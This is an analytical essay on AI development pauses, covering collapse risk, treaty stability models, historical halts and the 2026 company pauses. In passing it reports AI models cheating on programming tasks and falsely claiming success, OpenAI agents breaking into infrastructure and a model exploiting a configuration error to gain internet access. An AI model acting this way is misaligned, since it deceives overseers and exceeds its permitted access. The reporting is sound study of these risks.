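AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, since reviewers correct the others. Copies of one system also share blind spots, so a hundred studies by those copies that agree may be little more reliable than one. Existing models sometimes cheat or falsely claim success. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 percent. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including agents that secretly used data from the tests. They focused on faults with existing tests partly because mistakes are easier to catch in that work.

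Other sciences eventually correct such errors by experiment. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, until the experiments and theory of 1887 to 1905 led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the decisive experiment is to build the stronger system and see what it does, which a pause forbids. Researchers would have more time to check one another's work, but a mistake that nobody could see in existing systems might remain until the restart. After a collapse, researchers would be applying several years of untested conclusions to much stronger systems within a few weeks.

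Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the knowledge gained during a pause shares some flaw that makes it useless, and that the risk is then 75 percent. The overall risk would then be roughly 14 percent instead of 6.7 percent after a 24-month pause, and about 10 percent instead of 2.3 percent after a 36-month pause. A longer pause can reduce the risk from the shared flaw only if researchers use the time to look for it, for example by having independent groups work with different methods and different AI systems.

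### Who can use the knowledge after a collapse?

Published safety methods remain available after a treaty ends, and a laboratory restarting in a hurry has little reason to skip one that takes only a short training run. Methods that require months of expert work on each new system are much less useful in a surge, however good they are. Some safety knowledge is also held only within one company or by individual staff, so other laboratories can't use it.

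Gan shows how much sharing safety progress can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the leader pauses alone for 12 months to do safety research while the follower keeps going, and both takeoffs then run to completion. The probability of catastrophe is 94 percent if the follower relies on its own safety work, and 47 percent if it also adopts half of the leader's progress.

Safety knowledge could also affect whether a treaty holds. In Gan's model, each country complies because the other would restart development if it caught a violation. At the level of risk the scenario assumes, an immediate race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, so the threat isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible. Safety research therefore makes governments more willing to restart, as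 well as making a restart less deadly.

### Which institutions would outlast the pause?

A pause also produces organisations. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI, argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want this capacity, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability. A world that had kept up a pause for several years would already have built much of it, but it is unclear how much would still work immediately after a collapse.

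Of the institutions built during the pause, international inspectorates are the most vulnerable to its collapse, because inspectors can enter a data centre only while its government allows it. In Gan's agreement, a country that learns of a secret restart responds by restarting too. The threat of this response deters cheating, but carrying it out ends the agreement, and inspectors could then lose access just as capabilities start to rise. Their records of where the chips are would remain useful for a while. But if compute doubled every six months and nobody recorded the new chips, the records would cover only a quarter of the stock after a year.

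Domestic auditors and evaluators have a better chance, depending on how the pause ends. If a foreign rival breaks out, the laws that require companies to test their systems stay in force, though a government that has decided to race may suspend or ignore them. If a court strikes down the law behind the pause, any auditors who get their powers from that law lose them. Companies could still hire them for their skills, but nobody would have to act on their findings.

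Losing the evaluators when the pause collapses could cancel the benefit of a lot of safety research. Suppose again that an untested system is five times as dangerous as a tested one, and that without a pause evaluators would have tested every system. If the collapse ends all testing, step hazard becomes five times as high. Offsetting that increase takes about 19 months of safety research at the usual share, or about nine months with the freed compute.

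The public would also remember having paused once. Some supporters of an early pause argue that the first is the hardest, because many people assume that nobody can stop AI. After one pause, negotiators would have draft treaties and working methods, and voters would know that governments can act. Others expect a backlash if the pause was costly and no danger ever became visible. People in this debate often mention Covid-19, which left behind scientific knowledge and experience of making vaccines quickly, but perhaps also a better organised opposition to restrictions. Support for a second pause would probably depend heavily on why the first collapsed. Voters might be more willing to try again if inspectors had caught a cheat than if a court or a new government had ended an unpopular law.

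Governments' experience of running a pause helps only if they have time to use it. In Gan's model, takeoff still lasts about 11 months after a one-year halt, and governments might be able to restore the pause in that time. After a five-year halt they would have much more experience, but only about a month to agree on a response.

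## When is a longer pause worse than a shorter one?

A government that has to choose the length of a pause does not know whether the pause will hold. Let q be the chance that a long pause collapses. The long pause is safer than a short one that ends on schedule if

(1 − q) × R_kept + q × R_collapse < R_short

R_kept is the risk of catastrophe if the long pause runs to its end, R_collapse is the risk if it collapses, and R_short is the risk with the short pause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these risks are 10, 50 and 30 percent. The left side is then 10 + 40q percent, so the long pause is safer if q is below 0.5. For other risks, the limit is

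q* = (R_short − R_kept) / (R_collapse − R_kept)

If the risk after a collapse were 90 percent, q* would fall to 0.25. If that risk were below 30 percent, the long pause would be safer no matter how likely it was to collapse.

### What a late collapse has already bought

The 50 percent in this example needs justification, because a pause that collapses late has already provided more time than the short one would have. In Gan's simulations, where an unplanned ending is no worse than a planned one, a five-year pause that collapsed after three years would leave a risk of 2.3 percent even with the surge, compared with 6.7 percent for a two-year pause that ended on schedule.

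The collapse is worse than a shorter pause only if the risk after a restart rises with the length of the pause or the disorder of the collapse adds risk of its own. The first happens if danger increases so steeply with speed that it more than cancels the benefit of safety learning. In the three-year case, disorder would have to roughly triple the total hazard before the two-year pause was safer. That is conceivable, since the collapse in the earlier example, which ended all outside testing, raised step hazard fivefold.

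The longer a pause already is, the lower the chance of collapse must be for an extension to reduce the overall risk. If a collapse during an added year always leaves a risk of 10 percent, extending a pause from 24 to 36 months lowers the overall risk when the chance of collapse in that year is below 57 percent. Extending it from 36 to 48 months lowers the risk only if that chance is below about 9 percent, because the fourth year reduces the risk by just 0.8 percentage points if the pause doesn't collapse.

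This comparison assumes that the two pauses are equally likely to collapse in their early years. That may be wrong, because a rival has more to gain from breaking a long pause than a short one.

### How the backlog can break the agreement

In Gan's agreement model, the leading country can respond to a follower's secret restart by restarting too, but this works only if it finds out before the follower has caught up. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has the same gap to close but more compute, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two.

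To deter the follower from cheating, inspectors need a high enough chance of catching it within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if inspectors catch it, because the race resumes. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of detection reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This requirement is modest, but if inspectors only just met it, a country that cheated would still escape detection about two times in three.

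As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing and will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, the countries reach this limit in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country 1.8, so neither government would agree to pay for it, even though inspectors could still do the work.

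The growth in chips that makes a surge larger also makes a collapse more likely. By month 18.9, research capacity has roughly tripled, and a takeoff that would have taken 18 months would take about eight after a restart. A sixteenfold or thirty-twofold surge would require a pause years longer. In this example, the agreement would probably fail before a backlog of that size had built up.

The planned length matters too. Breaking out helps the follower draw level only if it can do so before the leader's scheduled restart, so in this example nobody can overtake the leader during a pause shorter than 12 months. A 24-month pause also lasts to its end, because both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until about month 17, and after that the follower has too little time left to catch up. By the same reasoning, the longest pause that can last to its end is just under 26 months.

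Gan's example is a 36-month pause. For about 13 months, from month 18.9 to month 31.8, a breakout could succeed and the countries would not do enough to deter it. A 36-month pause can therefore collapse before a 24-month pause would have ended. If it collapsed in month 18.9 and both countries restarted together, the risk would be about 12 percent, judging from the figures for 12 and 24 months. A 24-month pause that held would leave a risk of 6.7 percent. On these numbers, the longer pause is the better choice only if its chance of collapse is below about 45 percent.

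### What moves the date?

Countries can make an agreement last longer by improving its terms. If the treaty requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and each side has more to lose by ending it. The countries can then tolerate a window of 5.44 months and sustain cooperation through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. A breakout begun after that could not succeed before the scheduled restart at month 36, so the whole pause can hold.

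Other changes to Gan's example bring the date forward or prevent an agreement altogether.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
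| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower relies less on copying and more on its own research (59 percent of initial progress instead of 19) | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not copy | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

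The rows on near-equal rivals matter most for a treaty between great powers. Unlike a follower that copies, one that relies on its own research does not slow down as the gap closes, and it benefits fully from every new chip. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up from six months behind in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Between exact equals, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is worth little.

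### How far to trust the clock

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the date of 18.9 months depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the date can fall to month 12.4.

The example also assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries comply and 40 percent if both race, which are milder risks than the takeoff model produces. With the takeoff model's figures, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the first day, but countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails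 almost immediately at the usual monitoring cost.

The follower also might not benefit from overtaking the leader. If it restarts secretly on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen system. But the leader, with far more research capacity, still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6. Breaking out is worthwhile for the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, for example militarily. Gan also treats each review date separately, so the model does not show whether countries that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 would start cheating in month 15.

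Other estimates of how long a pause could last are guesses. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a forum post, reports the opinion of a contributor to the research group Anima Labs that restrictions on training could last no more than three or four years before someone broke them. One reason given is that a country can benefit from AI it keeps secret, whereas a nuclear weapon deters only if others know about it. The post offers no measurements to support the estimate.

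### Why a long pause might be hard to end

Matthew Barnett, writing in the 2023 debate on pausing, agreed that the surge would grow with the length of the pause, but argued that governments could foresee this. They might then be afraid to end a long pause, and might extend it repeatedly or lift it very slowly. A pause that officials intended to be temporary could become permanent in practice.

Barnett thought a strict standard of proof would have the same effect. Companies might need decades to prove that a new system was safe, because the system could hide its intentions even from close inspection. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

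If Barnett is right, slow reopening would prevent the surge, but only where governments still had a choice, and a collapse takes that choice away. R_short also assumes that the short pause ends on schedule, but the same fear could keep a government from restarting after two years. It may then end up running the long pause it had rejected, without having prepared for it.

Barnett also argued that a very long pause would become harder to enforce. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, technical progress could undo that increase within about a decade. More and more people could then afford to train dangerous systems, and Barnett thought that stopping them would probably require worldwide surveillance of research. Critics replied that states would abandon the pause rather than accept such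 surveillance, which would make a global police state less likely but the collapse of a very long pause more likely.

### Bostrom's case for a brief, late pause

A collapse is not the only reason to prefer a short pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. For them, waiting has a price, because about 170,000 people die each day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In the simplest version of the model, the delay that gives them the longest expected lives is

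t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk that an immediate launch kills everyone, and r is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1 in 40 before a successful launch (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 afterwards (m₁).

Long delays are best when safety work reduces risk at a moderate rate. If p₀ is 50 percent and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is a little over seven years. If it removes half each year, the best delay is just under four years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only 1 percent, an immediate launch is best under the formula, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

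Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Until someone builds a system that can do all kinds of work at a human level, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months after that, fast for about another year, moderate for several more years, and then very slow. In most of the scenarios, the best pause begins once such a system exists and lasts between a few months and a few years.

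The advice depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that if future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction. The advice also assumes that learning is fastest when the finished system is available. With Gan's constant rate of learning, an early pause is better. If Bostrom is right about timing, the surge is another reason to keep the pause short, because after a five-year halt that starts halfway up Gan's capability scale, takeoff lasts only days once development restarts.

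Bostrom also considers pauses whose length depends on evidence. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The best policy there is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A government that can do this need not choose between two years and five in advance, but it gives up the fixed end date that protects short pauses in Gan's example.

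### Which harms grow with length?

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. About half have little to do with how long the pause lasts:

- It comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it matters.
- Badly designed rules create paperwork without reducing the danger.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military.
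- Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and nobody listens to the next ones.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies the race.
- Some campaigners become extremists, and attitudes to AI polarise.
- Companies and other supporters of AI close ranks and push safety researchers aside.

The other seven probably do get worse over time:

- Development moves underground or to less scrupulous countries.
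- Parties to a treaty cheat, or accuse one another of cheating.
- The economy suffers, and people become more willing to fight over what there is.
- People live longer with the dangers of existing AI, and with other dangers that better AI might have reduced.
- The agencies that enforce the pause acquire too much power.
- Hardware and methods accumulate, and AI advances explosively when the pause ends. In the extreme case, consumer hardware becomes good enough to run dangerous systems.
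- The pause becomes permanent, and the benefits of advanced AI never arrive.

An opponent of long pauses cannot count all of these harms at full weight, because some follow from outcomes that exclude each other. A pause that becomes permanent, for example, neither collapses nor releases its backlog through an official restart. Each harm has to be multiplied by the probability of the outcome that leads to it. Bostrom gives no such probabilities, calls the list brief, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

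### Is the surge a second-order effect?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, notes that delay is the direct effect of a pause, while the surge is only a side effect. Side effects sometimes outweigh direct ones, but the essay argues that the burden of proof is on people who claim that this one does. For a pause to be harmful, safety researchers would have to learn mainly from nearly superhuman systems, and the surge would have to be so fast that they knew less when AI reached each level of capability than they would have without the pause.

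The author thinks that second condition is unlikely. A halt reduces demand for chips, research, engineering tools and staff all at once, so all of them would grow more slowly than before. Some of the remaining work must also be done in sequence. If using up the backlog takes as long as an ordinary takeoff, researchers get no less time with powerful systems. If takeoff would have lasted a couple of years, the backlog would do much damage only if it were used up within months, or a year at most.

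One commenter replied that over a three-year pause, new generations of chips would give 64 times as much compute per dollar, better methods would contribute another factor of 64, and rising budgets a factor of eight, for a total of about 32,000. The hardware figure is far too high. At the recent rate of 30 percent a year, compute per dollar would grow by a factor of 2.2 in three years.

Another commenter objected, more convincingly, that governments are most likely to ban only the largest training runs. Research would then continue almost as before, and existing systems would keep earning money and creating demand for chips. The essay's argument against a surge is strongest for a pause that halts all AI research, which is much harder to achieve.

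Gan's figures for safety knowledge support the essay's presumption if the freed compute goes to safety research, but not if all of it goes to customers for a year. Even with good safety work, the presumption weakens as a pause gets longer. The essay compares a pause with no pause, and the direct benefit is largest in that comparison. The choice between a three-year pause and a four-year one depends on what the fourth year adds, which is very little in Gan's simulations.

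### When one country pauses alone

A country that pauses alone can expect its pause to end, because a rival will eventually catch up. Bostrom considers it a relatively attractive option for a frontrunner to use its lead this way. Such a pause needs no treaty or international inspectorate, and it is unlikely to become permanent. How long the pause can last depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from following the leader.

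In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compiled estimates of how much China gains from following American AI work. It put Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones, and about 13 or 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. The second figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimates that leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories make up about half of that gap by training on the output of American models.

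ChinaTalk suspects the true dependence is greater, because Chinese developers also copy proven methods, benefit from leaks, and buy training data and practice environments after prices have dropped. It concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, since slower American progress would leave Chinese laboratories less to copy.

Independent evidence suggests a similar gap. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that put Kimi K3, probably the strongest Chinese model, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories stay close by copying American models at scale and exploiting loopholes in export controls, but it competes with those laboratories and favours stricter controls.

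These estimates allow a rough check on Gan's 12-month catch-up time. If a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and the elasticity is one half, its own research runs at a quarter of the leader's pace. By Gan's equation for a follower that copies nothing, it would need about 14 months after the leader stopped to close a gap of six and a half months. It could probably catch up sooner by copying the leader's existing models. The figures therefore support a national pause of roughly a year, but not one of several years.

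Within that year, pausing alone might be almost as safe as pausing jointly. Gan finds that a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the risk from 80 to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause. The treaty mainly adds the possibility of a longer pause. Both figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff, and without that assumption the leader's pause achieves little.

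A longer delay can raise the risk when the rival does not slow down. Gan considers a leader that never stops but limits the share of compute it gives to research. If that share is 2.5 percent, the risk is 57 percent, with 24 points from the leader's systems and 33 from the rival's. If it is 0.85 percent, the smallest share that keeps the leader ahead, takeoff lengthens to 47 months. The leader's systems then contribute 13 points, but the rival's contribute 59, so the risk rises to 72 percent.

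Preventing copying would allow a longer pause. Gan calculates that if the follower learned from the leader at half the usual rate, the leader could stop for 15.2 months instead of 12, and the risk would fall to 18 percent. Laboratories are already trying to prevent copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

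The safeguards are weakest for programming. Labs can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model to write software still see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes, and they can test the results. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese labs seem to have copied the most in programming, where they are also closest to American labs. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so a rival that had already learned it could keep advancing during an American pause, even with little else left to copy.

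## Have earlier halts ended in a surge?

No halt in frontier AI development has lasted for years, so the surges described so far were derived from equations. Evidence about real surges has to come from other technologies or from the short pauses AI companies took in 2026. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and concluded that there were no good ones.

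### Heninger's search

Heninger imagines that the world bans progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving, then lifts the ban completely. The overhang is the gap between what AI can do after the pause and what it could have done without one. If the worry about overhang is right, capabilities should rise extremely fast once the ban ends, until they are back on their old trend.

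To find the same pattern elsewhere, Heninger looked for technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines. For a case to match, something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to stop progress while the input kept improving. Progress then had to resume faster than before, because of the better input, and return to its trend. He went through several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced suddenly and from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly track a technology's cost and output over time. He also considered products that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

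The closest match was the land speed record. Speeds rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work. Nobody set another record until 1947, and there was no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft by then, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and another standstill followed. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car earlier and the jump would have been smaller.

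Heninger excluded optical cables and particle accelerators because no outside event had stopped progress in either. The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a steady trend, a standstill and a fast return. The fourth generation of cables needed three design changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones.

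The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient and other countries went on brewing and distilling. Heninger found no usable figures for production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. But consumption is a poor measure of production costs, especially during the Great Depression.

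His last comparison is nuclear power, which got steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Had that trend continued, reactors would now be a million times cheaper than they are. Even enthusiasts for deregulation hope only for a tenfold fall in costs, back to 1960s levels. Some readers replied that nuclear power is a good example of an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. One expected slow growth after deregulation while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster growth.

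### How much do the missing examples prove?

Heninger does not say how many of the graphs show real halts, which matters more than the total number of graphs. If there were only three halts, and each had a 50% chance of being followed by a surge, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of finding no surges. One reader who expected an AI pause to end in a surge similarly argued that pauses of any kind are very rare in the history of technology.

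Heninger's test, whether progress returns to the old trend, is also stricter than the argument about AI requires. In Gan's model, a laboratory never gets back to where it would have been without the halt, so its progress would fail the test however large the surge. The land speed record fell short of its trend in the same way.

Another reader of AI Impacts questioned whether the comparison works at all. Most technologies may be limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a halt, so no backlog builds up. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. The land speed record fits this argument, because what it lacked came from a different industry that the halt did not affect. Heninger's data therefore contain one clear case with the structure people fear for AI, and it produced a partial surge.

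But racing cars create almost no demand for jet engines, whereas AI developers are among the main customers for the chips they use. A ban on AI would therefore slow the development of chips more than the wartime halt slowed the development of jet engines.

Heninger gives other reasons why halts rarely end in a surge. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely, because the coalition that passed it still exists and the industry that opposed it has become poorer. He gives the example of genetic engineering, where the American National Academy of Sciences called a halt in 1974 to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines in 1975. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974. He adds that a ban deters investors and leads students to choose other careers.

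These are good reasons to expect a slow restart after a ban that a government relaxes by choice. They apply less well to a collapse, in which a government drops the limits because a rival is pulling ahead. That government may then pay for the research itself. Heninger still thinks a hardware overhang is plausible, but not the most likely result of a temporary pause. He expects progress to resume at a similar or slower rate, if anyone lifts the ban at all.

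### Battleships after 1936

Readers of the study suggested naval building as a counterexample. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan stopped building battleships for ten years, with few exceptions, and limited any new ship to 35,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt through 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936.

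Building resumed immediately. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937. The United States followed in October, and in November Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the treaty size. Japanese designers had started work on it in 1934, while the limits were still in force. All the parties had two years' notice, so the end of the treaties was more like a scheduled restart than a collapse.

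The largest increase came later, in aircraft carriers. The United States entered the Second World War with seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier. By the end of the war it had added more than two dozen fleet and light carriers and dozens of escort carriers, but only ten battleships. One reader counted each escort carrier as 30 percent of a fleet carrier and calculated that American carrier strength had grown about eightfold. On this view, aircraft were the input that had kept improving. Engineers built stronger engines and better airframes between the wars, and the new carriers put them to use.

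The timing suggests that war, rather than the end of the treaties, caused the surge. Congress voted in 1934 to build up to the treaty limits, and in 1938 to expand the fleet by a fifth. It passed the biggest programme, a 70 percent expansion, in July 1940, three and a half years after the treaties lapsed and a month after the fall of France. Another participant in the discussion replied that any war with Japan would have led to heavy American shipbuilding, and that without the war the navy would never have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945.

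Heninger later checked the tonnage of the world's navies from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He decided not to trust the data because it mixed warships with supply ships and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought a country's tonnage depends mostly on how threatened it feels and how much it therefore spends.

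Rivalry explains most of the naval surge, with some contribution from preparation during the halt and a smaller one from better aircraft. The surge is therefore poor evidence that stored technology causes a surge by itself, but better evidence that the end of a treaty between rivals can coincide with a sharp rise in spending. A similar rise in spending could take AI beyond its old trend.

### Nuclear tests after 1961

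The nuclear test moratorium is a closer match. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no inspectors and no signed treaty. France took no part and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September.

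The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these yearly counts for the two main powers.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The Soviet Union carried out all 59 of its 1961 tests in the last four months of the year. One of them, on 30 October, was a bomb of about 50 megatons, still the largest explosion people have set off. From 1959 to 1962, the Soviet Union averaged about 34 tests a year, almost exactly its number for 1958, so by the end of 1962 it had made up for the whole halt. The United States averaged about 26, fewer than in 1957. The 1958 figures are unusually high because both countries hurried to test before the moratorium began.

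A backlog of untested ideas explains part of the surge. Weapons laboratories stayed open during the moratorium, and their designers kept producing ideas that only a test could check. Los Alamos also ran a few dozen tiny experiments, each releasing less energy than a pound of explosive. Rivalry explains why both countries tested the backlog so quickly after the moratorium ended, and why the United States ran so many tests in 1962.

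Preparation best explains the difference between the two countries. Both had stopped testing for almost three years, but the Soviet Union tested within days of its announcement and kept going for months, which required a test series ready to run. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume. The United States managed a few underground tests from mid-September and did not begin its large series in the Pacific until April 1962.

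In an address on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing nuclear tests in secret while it negotiated. He argued that the United States could not have done the same, because a free society cannot keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that may never happen. If the same holds for AI, the party that plans the collapse of a pause surges at once, and the others spend months catching up. Gan's model omits this delay because it assumes that both countries restart together.

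The comparison has limits. The number of nuclear tests is more like the number of training runs than a measure of what the resulting systems can do. Nuclear weapons also do not help to design their successors. And the surge did not prevent another agreement. In August 1963, less than two years after the collapse, the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones.

### Termination shock in the climate

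Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles released by aircraft into the stratosphere, but it would not remove greenhouse gases. If emissions continued, the gases would accumulate while the temperature stayed level, and suddenly stopping the geoengineering would bring on the warming it had prevented. Climate scientists call this termination shock.

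The return can be very fast. Matthews and Caldeira (2007), in *Transient climate–carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering*, found that warming after a sudden stop could reach twenty times the rate of the time, or about 4°C a decade. A simple approximation shows why:

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

T is the actual temperature, T* is the temperature that the accumulated gases would eventually produce, and τ is the time the upper ocean and atmosphere take to respond. If geoengineering stops while masking 2°C of warming, and τ is five years, temperatures initially rise by 0.4°C a year. Doubling the masked warming doubles that initial rate. The masked warming grows as long as emissions continue, so a longer intervention makes a sudden stop worse.

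AI has no equivalent of T*, the temperature towards which physics pulls the climate whatever people do. To return to the old trend, developers would have to build every system they had missed, and being further behind would not in itself make them faster.

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that a sudden stop is much less likely than people assume. Particles stay in the stratosphere for about a year, so governments would have some months to resume before much warming returned. If the countries involved kept spare equipment, and a few powerful ones could each take over, the system should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes. A country that no longer wanted geoengineering could phase it out slowly.

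Part of this applies to AI. The harm comes from a long interruption of the restraint, so it matters whether somebody can restore it in time. But a second ban on training would not remove systems that developers have already built, whereas replacement aircraft can cool the planet again. Governments might also have only weeks to act once a long AI halt ends, rather than the months that lingering particles would allow.

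### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused twice. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted other work one workload at a time as each met the new security rules, and gave priority to safety research.

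OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on a model called Astra on 7 August because it thought the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent because researchers found other uses for most of the freed chips. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

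The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and told reporters it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company restarted with internet access blocked, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

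Anthropic's pause covers a different stage, pretraining, which is the first and most expensive part of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, the company's head announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work is not far enough along by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

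Outsiders cannot check these dates. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a 26 October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

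### Did anything speed up afterwards?

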